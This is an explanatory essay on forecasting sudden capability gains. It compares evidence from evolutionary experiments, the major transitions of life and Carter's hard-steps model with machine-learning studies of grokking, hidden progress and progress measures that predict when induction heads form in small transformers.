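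One success in 29 million random programs is about 25 bits of luck on Yudkowsky's scale. This rate can be measured by sampling programs without running a soup, so the odds of the first replicator can be forecast in this artificial world. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could have foreseen the first replicator, but the observers in his story did not know what replication was or how to test for it, and this forecast requires both.

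The length of the shortest replicator also gives a rough idea of how likely replicators are to appear. In the Forth version, a single byte can copy itself into a partner, and about 500 of 131,072 random programs would start with that byte. The shortest replicator the team could write takes 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in a modified version, and neither soup produced one. Other replicators may exist that nobody has thought of, so these lengths don't give exact probabilities. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say they have no general theory of which languages will produce replicators.

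### Stick insects over thirty years

Surroundings change in the wild, so evolution there might be much less repeatable than in a laboratory. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* (Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten separate populations of a Californian stick insect, *Timema cristinae*, using data spanning 30 years. Some of the insects are plain green, which makes them hard to see on a shrub with broad leaves, and others have a white stripe, which makes them hard to see on a shrub with needle-like leaves.

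In all ten populations, striped insects tended to decline after years in which they were unusually common and increase after years in which they were rare. This is probably because birds learn to look for whichever form is common, which gives the rarer one an advantage. Counting errors alone could produce a similar pattern, because an unusually high count is usually followed by a lower one. However, field experiments also showed that the rare form has an advantage.

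Each population fluctuated around its own average, and the relative abundance of the two shrubs explained 93% of the differences between these averages. Someone who counted the shrubs could therefore have forecast well how common stripes would be. The frequency of stripes in the previous year would have suggested whether they were about to increase or decline.

These findings all concern forms that already existed. Nosil and colleagues also looked at how new colour patterns had originated and found several large rearrangements of DNA. They concluded that over longer periods evolution depends on which mutations happen to arise. The stick insects are good evidence that selection repeats itself when the same variants are present, but weaker evidence that new capabilities can be forecast.

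### Which forecasts could have succeeded

In most of these experiments, a well-informed forecaster could have predicted that something new would appear. How well they could have predicted what it would be, when it would appear and in which run varies more between experiments.

| Case | What | When | In a particular run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrate under Lenski's conditions | Possible from the genome and the medium | No | No |
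| Citrate under direct selection | Yes, and the Idaho team did so | Roughly | Odds only |
| EQU with simpler functions rewarded | Yes, as a possibility | No | Odds only |
| Replicators in BFF | Yes, as a possibility | Odds only | Odds only |
| Replicators in Forth | Yes | Roughly | Almost certain |
| New colour patterns in stick insects | No | No | No |

The fitness curve doesn't fit in this table because it predicts how much and how soon the bacteria will improve, not what they will be able to do. It is the clearest success for extrapolation, but it tracks the combined effect of many changes rather than a single capability.

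The new capability was easiest to predict when the experimenters had supplied an unused food or a reward. Predicting what evolution will produce when nobody has set a target is much harder. The Idaho team's forecast is the most impressive in the table, because the team made it beforehand and got both the ability and the type of mutation right. They relied on knowledge of a particular gene and an earlier accident, and a trend in the bacteria's fitness would not have helped them.

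Most of the odds in the table come from the runs themselves. They would help forecast another run under the same conditions, but nobody could have worked out the 46% figure from the list of rewards before the first Avida run. Replicators in BFF are a partial exception, because random sampling gives the odds that one will arise, but not that it will spread.

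## What the major transitions in the history of life can tell a forecaster

The major transitions are the largest gains in capability that any optimising process has produced, but nobody can rerun them as biologists rerun experiments on bacteria. So the evidence is mainly how many times each one happened and when.

### The eight transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions, which they defined mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. In many of them, things that had reproduced separately could then reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. For example, the eukaryotic cell, which makes up all animals, plants and fungi, probably began as a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, another kind of microbe.

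| Transition | Approximate date | Known origins |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules enclosed in compartments | Before 3.5 billion years ago | One surviving lineage |
| Separate genes joined into chromosomes | Before 3.5 billion years ago | One surviving lineage |
| DNA and proteins in place of RNA, with a genetic code | Before 3.5 billion years ago | One surviving lineage |
| Eukaryotic cells | 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago | One surviving lineage |
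| Sexual reproduction | By 1.2 to 1.05 billion years ago | One, probably along with eukaryotes |
| Bodies made of many specialised cells | Animals before 540 million years ago | More than 40 for multicellularity of any kind |
| Colonies with members that don't breed | At least 100 million years ago | Several, including ants, termites and naked mole-rats |
| Human societies with language | Uncertain; oldest artwork about 80,000 years ago | One |

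Most of these dates come from *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) and *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). The dates are rough because an innovation must be older than its first clear trace in the rocks.

Mills and colleagues call it a category error to treat Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions as a set of obstacles on the way to intelligence, as several writers have done, because the list was not meant to trace the steps that led to humans. It includes insect colonies, which contributed nothing to our ancestry, and leaves out oxygen-producing photosynthesis, without which animals would have had no oxygen to breathe.

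Whether a transition counts as unique also depends on how finely someone describes it. Multicellularity has arisen more than 40 times, so a forecaster watching single-celled life could reasonably have expected some lineage to evolve it. At least five living lineages have complex multicellular bodies. Of these, only animals have cells that can swallow other cells, because the cells of plants and mushrooms have walls.

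### Why old innovations look unique

If the innovations that seem to have evolved only once really were improbable, nobody could have confidently predicted them. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, questioned whether they had evolved only once. He compared 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique, such as the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved more than once, such as eyes and venom injection. The supposedly unique ones were significantly more likely to date from before 540 million years ago.

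Vermeij thought this pattern came from lost evidence. A lineage that evolves an innovation often produces few species. Vermeij looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Mills and colleagues report that between half and three-quarters of those with a fossil record had five species or fewer. Small groups die out easily, so after a billion years the one large group that survived will look like the only one that ever evolved the innovation. Two closely related lineages can also change so much over that time that their DNA no longer shows they acquired the innovation separately.

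Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an innovation arises in ten lineages and each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving living descendants. If any survive, there is about a 60% chance that exactly one does, and biologists would then think the innovation had arisen only once.

A transition that seems to have happened only once may also have happened in lineages that died out without a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their chloroplasts more than a billion years ago by taking in a photosynthetic bacterium, and for a long time this seemed to have happened only once. But about 100 million years ago an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a different photosynthetic bacterium, which has been evolving into something like a chloroplast. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and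 died out a billion years ago, nobody would now know about them.

An innovation can also be easy to evolve and still appear only once, because the first lineage to evolve it takes the opportunity from later ones. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) makes this argument about phototrophy, the use of light for energy. Microbes have evolved two different forms of it, one based on chlorophyll and the other on a pigment called retinal. The first uses the available light more efficiently and the second uses the cell's protein more efficiently, so neither drives out the other, but together they leave little room for a third. The same may be true of the origin of life. Existing organisms would probably eat any new replicator, and the oxygen that photosynthesis added to the air destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

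Vermeij concluded that much of life's history would repeat itself. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he expected photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even language to reappear in a rerun, though at different times and in somewhat different forms. His explanation for innovations that seem to have arisen only once, that evidence of other origins has been lost, works less well for language than for the genetic code, because language is recent and there has been little time to lose the evidence. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, may have had language before they died out, but they were too closely related to us to count as much of a separate test.

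Vermeij's argument makes it unsafe to infer from a single known occurrence that an ancient innovation was improbable. But missing evidence doesn't show what was missing, so it is equally unsafe to infer that the innovation was likely.

### Carter's hard steps

The dates of the transitions may be no better as evidence than their count. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that it can be badly misleading to infer that a step that took a billion years was harder than one that took ten million.

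Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.6 billion years old. Carter noticed that this is comparable to the Sun's useful lifetime, which he took to be about 10 billion years, although evolution and the burning of a star have no obvious connection. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. It would be an unexplained coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. He therefore preferred to think that it usually takes far longer, so most suitable planets never produce observers.

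This conclusion depends on a selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded, so they all look back on an unbroken series of successes, whether the chance of the whole series was one in two or one in a trillion.

Carter called a step hard if its expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. Suppose that, once the previous step is complete, step number i happens at a constant average rate λᵢ. If the window is T years long and λᵢT is small, the chance of that step happening within the window is about λᵢT. For n steps that have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all is about

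P = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

Dividing by n! accounts for the steps' fixed order. The chance grows as Tⁿ, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to complete five hard steps.

On the few planets where a very unlikely step happens within the available window, it is almost equally likely to happen at any time in that window. If a step has an expected wait of 100 billion years and the window is 5.5 billion years, the chance that it first happens in a particular year is only about 5% lower at the end of the window than at the start. A step with an expected wait of 100 trillion years is a thousand times less likely to happen in the window, but if it does, it is also almost equally likely to happen at any time.

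The dates of n hard steps therefore behave like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, whose average length is T/(n + 1). With five steps and 5.5 billion years, that gives

5.5 / 6 = 0.92 billion years

on average between one step and the next, and also between the last step and the end of the window. The rates have dropped out of the calculation. Someone who finds that eukaryotes took a billion years to appear, and language another billion and a half, cannot conclude that language was the harder of the two, because two hard steps of very unequal difficulty would produce the same average gaps.

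### How well the dates fit

Mills and colleagues collected the hard steps that eight earlier publications had proposed. The lists ranged from two steps to ten, and only the origin of life and the origin of humans appeared in all of them. The five steps proposed most often were the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion in the example.

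This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real dates are if anything too regular. Points placed at random on a line are usually quite unevenly spaced. In the example, a typical gap would differ from the average by nearly 0.8 billion years, but the real gaps vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. All four real gaps are at least about half a billion years long, which would happen only about one time in ten if the steps were hard and their dates random. Some writers also used even spacing to judge whether a step was hard, which may have influenced the candidates they chose.

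The estimated number of hard steps is uncertain too, because it depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Carter assumed about 5 billion more years, which implied one or two steps. Later climate models suggested that complex life has only about one billion years left before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot or leaves plants with too little carbon dioxide. If the Earth became habitable 4.5 billion years ago, the formula gives between four and five steps. With 1.9 billion years left, the upper end of the range that Mills and colleagues cite, it gives fewer than three.

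A single date can be weak evidence of how easily something happens. People often infer that life starts easily because it may have begun within 200 million years of the Earth becoming habitable. But if the origin of life was one of five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, it would still happen that early about 17% of the time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that life would have to have begun within about 5 million years to rule out the possibility that its origin is extremely rare.

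### Rare steps or a slow environment

Earlier work on Carter's model assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead assumed a set of steps and used their dates to estimate the expected waiting time for each, allowing for the fact that observers would not exist if any step had failed.

They used Bayesian statistics, which begins with a weight for each possible answer (the prior) and adjusts the weights to fit the data. Their prior gave equal weight to every tenfold range of waiting times, so a wait of 1 to 10 billion years was as likely as one of 10 to 100 billion. The waiting times ran from roughly the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. For three transitions (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), the prior put 27% of the weight on combinations of waiting times with at least a 1% chance of producing intelligence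 while the Earth is habitable. After they included the transitions' dates, this fell to about 0.2%.

The dates ruled out short waits. If a transition has an expected wait of 100 million years, the chance that it takes at least a billion is only about 1 in 22,000. But the dates could not rule out long waits, however extreme, because successful planets look much the same whether the expected wait is a hundred billion years or a billion billion. Most of the remaining probability went to very long waits simply because the prior had included so many of them.

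Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how much the prior would have to change. With three transitions and a maximum wait of 40 billion years each, about 10% of the weight would go to combinations that give intelligence a better than one-in-ten chance. They consider such a limit unrealistically low, because a transition might need a precise combination of rare events. They may be right, but that argument depends on biochemistry rather than the fossil record. The dates suggest that the steps were not quick, but the conclusion that intelligence is astronomically rare comes mostly from the prior.

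Mills and colleagues reject an assumption that both Carter and this calculation rely on, that each step could have happened as soon as the previous one was complete. The Earth's air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the planet's history so far. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

| Development | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level |
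|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001 to 0.4% |
| Animals | About 0.1 to 1%, though disputed |
| Permanent human settlement | 53 to 59% |
| Fires in the open air | About 88% |

On these figures, humans could have lived permanently on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. The slow build-up of oxygen would then explain why they arrived near the end of the habitable period, without any need for improbable steps. Photosynthesis may also have been delayed, if the early oceans were too hot for the bacteria that first evolved it. Mills and colleagues argue that all the steps might have been likely once conditions allowed them, and that each appears to have happened only once because evidence of other instances was lost or because the first lineage kept others out.

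Oxygen explains some of the delays much better than others. Eukaryotes could have had enough oxygen from about 2.2 billion years ago, but their oldest accepted fossils are more than half a billion years younger. By some estimates, animals also appeared hundreds of millions of years after the air could support them. The explanation is also incomplete because photosynthesis produced the oxygen. If photosynthesis was itself a hard step, the later transitions that needed oxygen still depended on an improbable event. Mills and colleagues say that they haven't falsified the hard-steps model, and that a version of it would still hold if the rise of oxygen was improbable.

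Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version that accounted for oxygen, assuming that land vertebrates were impossible until 800 million years ago and that intelligence was impossible until they appeared. This gave more weight to short waits, but more than 60% of the weight still went to combinations with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, because their prior still allowed enormous waits. They also argued that chance explains all of the long delays with fewer assumptions than an environmental explanation would need. Mills and colleagues can answer that the changes in the atmosphere are well documented and that leaving them out is also a large assumption.

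Telescopes may soon be able to look for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, and the observations could eventually settle the matter. Most such planets that are old enough should have oxygen if Mills and colleagues are right, but few should if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

The two explanations differ in what a forecaster could have predicted. If the steps were rare accidents, a forecaster watching the Earth closely would have had no warning of the next one. If the environment held them back, a forecaster who measured oxygen levels could have said that humans were impossible a billion years ago and had become possible by about 400 million years ago, but could not have named the lineage that would produce them. A forecaster can use an oxygen threshold, like a minimum size for language models, to judge when to rule something out.

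### Whether intelligence is hard to produce

Several writers have argued that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines whether the selection effect undermines this argument. It contrasts two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that evolution produces one on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, civilisations would observe that evolution had produced them, so our existence doesn't show which is true.

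Philosophers disagree about even that. The Self-Indication Assumption says we should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply. If one possible universe contains 10 civilisations and another contains 10 billion, our existence would make the second a billion times more likely, other things being equal. The assumption therefore strongly favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily. But it would also favour any bizarre theory that includes enough observers, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues didn't adopt it. Shulman and Bostrom note that it supports easy intelligence with almost no need for evidence about evolution, and that some people will find this objectionable.

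Without this assumption, the best evidence comes from species that are not our ancestors. Human observers could exist only if our own lineage became intelligent, but their existence did not require intelligent octopuses or crows, so the selection effect does not explain why those animals are clever. Shulman argues in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants must have evolved their intelligence fairly easily from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. If that level of intelligence had needed a very lucky step after the main animal groups separated, it would be hard to explain why several of them reached it.

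Shulman left open what this implies for human intelligence:

- It may also be fairly easy to evolve from that starting point.
- There may be a hard step between a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence and a human's.
- The common ancestor may already have had an unusually extendable kind of brain, which was itself the lucky part.

The third possibility is the most difficult for a forecaster because all the intelligent animals inherited the same early nervous system. Their later successes are separate tests of what evolution can build from that nervous system, but they are not evidence of how hard it was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but rules out many specific ways it could have been hard. They therefore think evolution should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

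A capability can be feasible without anyone being able to reach it by rerunning evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate 10²⁵ neurons, roughly the number in all the world's animals, over a billion years of evolution. To finish in a year, a computer would need to run at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Even the lower figure means more than 10³⁸ operations in total, about a hundred trillion times as many as Google used to train PaLM. They thought that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, for example by selecting directly for intelligence instead of for resistance to parasites. But they couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, which leaves the estimate too uncertain to help predict timing.

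### From apes to humans to neural networks

The last stretch of human evolution has influenced AI forecasts the most, because it seems to show a large gain from a small change. "Surprised by Brains" relied on the contrast between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made the argument more precise. If each improvement in intelligence had needed exponentially more work from natural selection than the one before, later improvements should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky inferred that returns on further improvement did not collapse, though he called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

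Carter's model gives Yudkowsky some support. Each of these two stretches lasted roughly two million years. If each had ended in a separate hard step, out of five in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance of the two falling so close together would be about 0.2%, so probably at most one of them ended in a hard step. But one hard step shortly before *Homo erectus* would still fit the dates, and it could have made everything that followed possible. The later gains came quickly once they had begun, but the short interval is very little evidence of how likely they were to begin.

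An interval is also a crude measure of how much selection took place, because population sizes changed and so did the advantage of being clever. For instance, an animal that is likely to die young gains little from learning better, so the same improvement could take much longer in a more dangerous place.

Some AI researchers object that the comparison fails for a different reason, which is that evolution and gradient descent store what they learn differently. Evolution changes genes, which only specify a brain that must then learn during the animal's life. A genome is far too small to list the connections in that brain. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its offspring must start again. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that store what a network has learned, and each training step builds on the previous one. Training a network is therefore more like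 a brain learning during one lifetime than like the evolution of brains.

This suggests another explanation for the sudden rise of humans. Once people could teach each other well enough, knowledge built up over generations instead of disappearing with each death. A small change in the brain that made individuals only a little better at learning could then have had enormous effects. Neural networks face no equivalent barrier, since they keep what they learn throughout training and start with text that already records much of what humans know. If this explanation is right, the jump from apes to humans is poor evidence that a slightly larger network will suddenly become far more capable.

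Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend entirely on that jump. He pointed out that farming, science and computers brought humans enormous gains, but that humans couldn't use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its abilities to improve its own design or obtain faster hardware, and then use the improved version to do it again. The objection about how learning accumulates does not apply to this possibility. But human evolution contains no example of the product of an optimising process beginning to improve the process. Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to model the returns on such improvements because he distrusted comparisons with earlier events.

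The selection effect is much weaker for neural networks than for the history of life. Researchers exist whether or not a network learns to add, so they can count the runs that fail, as Zhao and colleagues did. Developers bring back some of the effect when they publish only their successes, but failed runs leave records that someone could check, unlike planets where life never started.

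## Whether anything shows before a sudden gain

Most of what came before the major transitions left no trace, but researchers can save copies of a neural network throughout training and examine them later. If something inside the network changes well before its test score does, a forecaster who knows what to measure could predict a sudden gain. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a model may gradually learn several features that a task requires and then combine them into a working mechanism, while the test records only the eventual success. A progress measure is a quantity computed from a model's internals that changes before its score does.

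### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show its digits or size. They trained each network on part of the table of answers for one operation and tested it on the rest.

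In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Within 1,000 steps it answered nearly all the training questions correctly, which it could do by memorising them. It had very little success on the other half until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking". A smooth score such as loss would not have helped predict the gain, because the loss on the unseen questions rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

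The delay before the networks generalised varied systematically with the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training data covered 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Removing five points would therefore make it five to eight times as long. But on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, so a flat score alone can't be used to tell whether a gain is coming.

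Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They attributed grokking to a difference in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of a network's parameters.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it suddenly began to answer the unseen pairs correctly. By examining the finished network, they found that it had turned addition into rotation:

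1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the frequency k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. It combines the positions of a and b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the position of a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
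4. It repeats this for five frequencies and adds up the results.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. If all five of the network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) count equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the correct one scores 5. The loss rose sharply when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

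They then went back through training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method works on its own. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training questions when it can't use those frequencies, so it shows how much the network still relies on memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
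|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | It does not use the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The cleanup comes from weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It favours the rotation method, which needs smaller parameters than memorising does. The test score therefore jumped after the network had learned the method. By then, the progress measures had been changing for up to 8,000 epochs.

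However, nobody could have used these measures to forecast the gain in that run, because they depend on five frequencies that the researchers identified only after training. Networks trained with other seeds settled on other frequencies. Another measure, of how concentrated the weight is in a few frequencies, doesn't require knowing which ones, but it rose sharply only during the cleanup. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the sudden gain would come.

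The measures don't transfer easily to other tasks either. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the frequency-based method as specific to modular addition. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), different frequency measures tracked progress on addition and on multiplication.

### Hidden progress in learning parities

On some tasks, partial knowledge doesn't improve the score. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parity problems like those in the artificial test of separate skills. The networks had to predict whether certain positions in a string of bits held an odd or even number of 1s, without information about which positions mattered. If three positions out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that has found two of the three positions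 still does no better than guessing, because the third bit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. Most of the networks showed no improvement for a long time and then improved rapidly.

The networks do not seem to have been learning by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have finished early, but none finished much earlier than the median. Making the network wider also sped up learning less than adding more random searchers would. The researchers proved for some simple networks that, from the start of training, the gradient is slightly different for the positions that matter than for those that don't. Each step adds a little to this difference.

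Barak and colleagues detected progress by tracking the largest change in any parameter since the start of training. This change grew steadily while the score was flat, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random answers. Unlike restricted loss, this measure doesn't require knowing the solution, but it doesn't predict when the gain will happen.

The time a network took also depended much more on its random starting values than on the examples then used to train it. Some of the variation between training runs is therefore fixed before training begins, and a forecaster who could interpret the starting values might be able to make a more definite prediction instead of only giving odds. The researchers did not show how to do this.

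Nanda and colleagues tentatively explain why such progress stays hidden. In a mechanism with several parts, each part is useful only if the others work, so improving one part barely helps at first. As an invented example, suppose two parts each start at 1% of full strength and each grows in proportion to the other. Suppose also that the benefit is the product of their strengths. Halfway through the time they take to reach full strength, each part is at 10%, but the benefit is only 1%. Three-quarters of the way through, the benefit is only 10%. A forecaster who plotted the strength of either part on a logarithmic scale would see a straight line and could predict early on when the gain would come, but would have to know which part to plot.

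### Fifty language models and their attention patterns

The experiments so far used artificial tasks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden gains in language models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each run had 154 saved checkpoints, most 1,000 training steps apart.

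They tested four simple capabilities: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. They used one prompt for each capability and counted a model as having gained the capability if its top choice for the next token was correct at the end of training. They then looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top choice was correct.

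For copying, the probability of the correct token shot up at widely different training steps depending on the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, but all ten seeds did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Larger models also gained the capabilities earlier on average. Zhao and colleagues found that luck affects final scores, and here it also affects timing, since runs that all succeed may still do so at different times.

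The researchers compared the checkpoints just before and after each gain to find out what changed, focusing on attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded one head's pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced that head's pattern with the recorded one and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. After testing every head this way, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads at the same time.

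Giving the earlier checkpoint attention patterns from after the gain restored most of the missing performance, although the checkpoint kept all its own parameters. This suggests that the rest of the mechanism was largely in place just before the gain, and that the model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the copying task, one head had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the token it needed to copy. Some recovery was expected, because the researchers chose the heads by how much they helped on the same prompt. The test also required patterns from after the gain, so it helps to explain the gain but could not have forecast it.

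Even the training step at which a gain appears depends on the prompt. Different copying prompts began to work at different steps in the same model. In the largest models, the sets of 16 heads for two prompts overlapped about five times as much as random sets would on average, but for one seed the overlap was barely above chance. Any single step given for when a model learned to copy is therefore approximate, as is any single size given for when models can add.

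### Why some patterns are hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a single correct attention pattern, which ordinary text lacks. In this sparse linear-map task, a small transformer receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of three input bits. A fixed table specifies which three positions to use for each new bit, and the network has to learn them.

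The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell suddenly each time the network learned a row of the table. In the case the researchers examined closely, two heads learned the row together. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders. When the researchers nudged every head towards the correct positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant positions instead of three, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

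Sparsity here means how few of the inputs matter. The task was easiest when each new bit depended on one input or on all of them, and hardest when it depended on about half. This is probably partly because the number of possibilities varies. With 16 inputs, there is one way to choose all the positions, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 inputs, the networks nearly always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each bit depended on one input or on all of them. Longer inputs must also make learning harder in some other way, because there are only 496 ways to choose two positions from 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose three from 16, which a network could learn.

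A second task, predicting successive rows of cellular automata, confirmed the effect of length. Longer rows meant longer periods without progress, and with 512 cells no network made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the networks had help finding the three relevant cells, the period without progress lasted only about 100 steps at any length.

These results suggest that a capability should tend to come late and suddenly if it depends on finding a few scattered tokens in a long text. A forecaster can use this before training starts, but has to know what pattern the capability requires. More attention heads sped up learning in both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern, and this may be one reason larger models learn earlier. The language models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the capabilities were elementary.

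### Signals that do not require the algorithm

Most of the obvious candidates for a more general warning sign come late. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of a network's parameters usually changes at or after grokking, and measures of the complexity of its parameter matrices give little warning. The paper instead proposes measuring how cleanly the network's internal representations separate the possible answers. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) defines the warning as the point when a geometric measure exceeds both ten times its initial level and a fixed minimum. A fixed rule like this is better than pointing to a bend in a graph afterwards.

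The most ambitious attempts use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning moves between solutions of different complexity. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient λ, which *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) defines using the parameter settings around a solution. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If λ is 5, halving ε divides the volume by 32, and if λ is 10, by 1,024. When λ is low, many nearby settings work almost as well, and the theory treats the solution as simpler.

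The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. After n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 20. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 1,040 examples and then switches. Nothing in the formula jumps, but the learner's behaviour does.

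Forecasting the switch, however, would require the loss and λ of a solution that the network has not found yet. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to gradient descent, the usual training method, is a conjecture. That paper associates sudden gains with rapid rises in λ, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts that the influence of individual training examples peaks at the transition. Changes that coincide with a gain can help to date it but give no warning. How far the theory can predict when a model will grok is still a research question in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025).

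### A forecast tested in advance

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested a warning sign on training runs that took place after he had fixed his rule. The capability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Earlier research had shown that this requires two attention heads working together. One, the previous-token head, records which token came before each token. The other uses those records to find what followed A last time. The previous-token head forms first, so Howe used its formation as the warning sign.

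Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the order of the alarms matched the order of the gains almost perfectly. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the gain had almost begun. After calibrating on half of the runs, Howe forecast a 300-step interval for each of the other 15, and every gain fell inside its interval. Always guessing the middle of the range could have been wrong by up to 875 steps. Without changing the rule, he then forecast 10 out of 10 runs correctly with a wider network and 9 out of 10 with a new artificial language.

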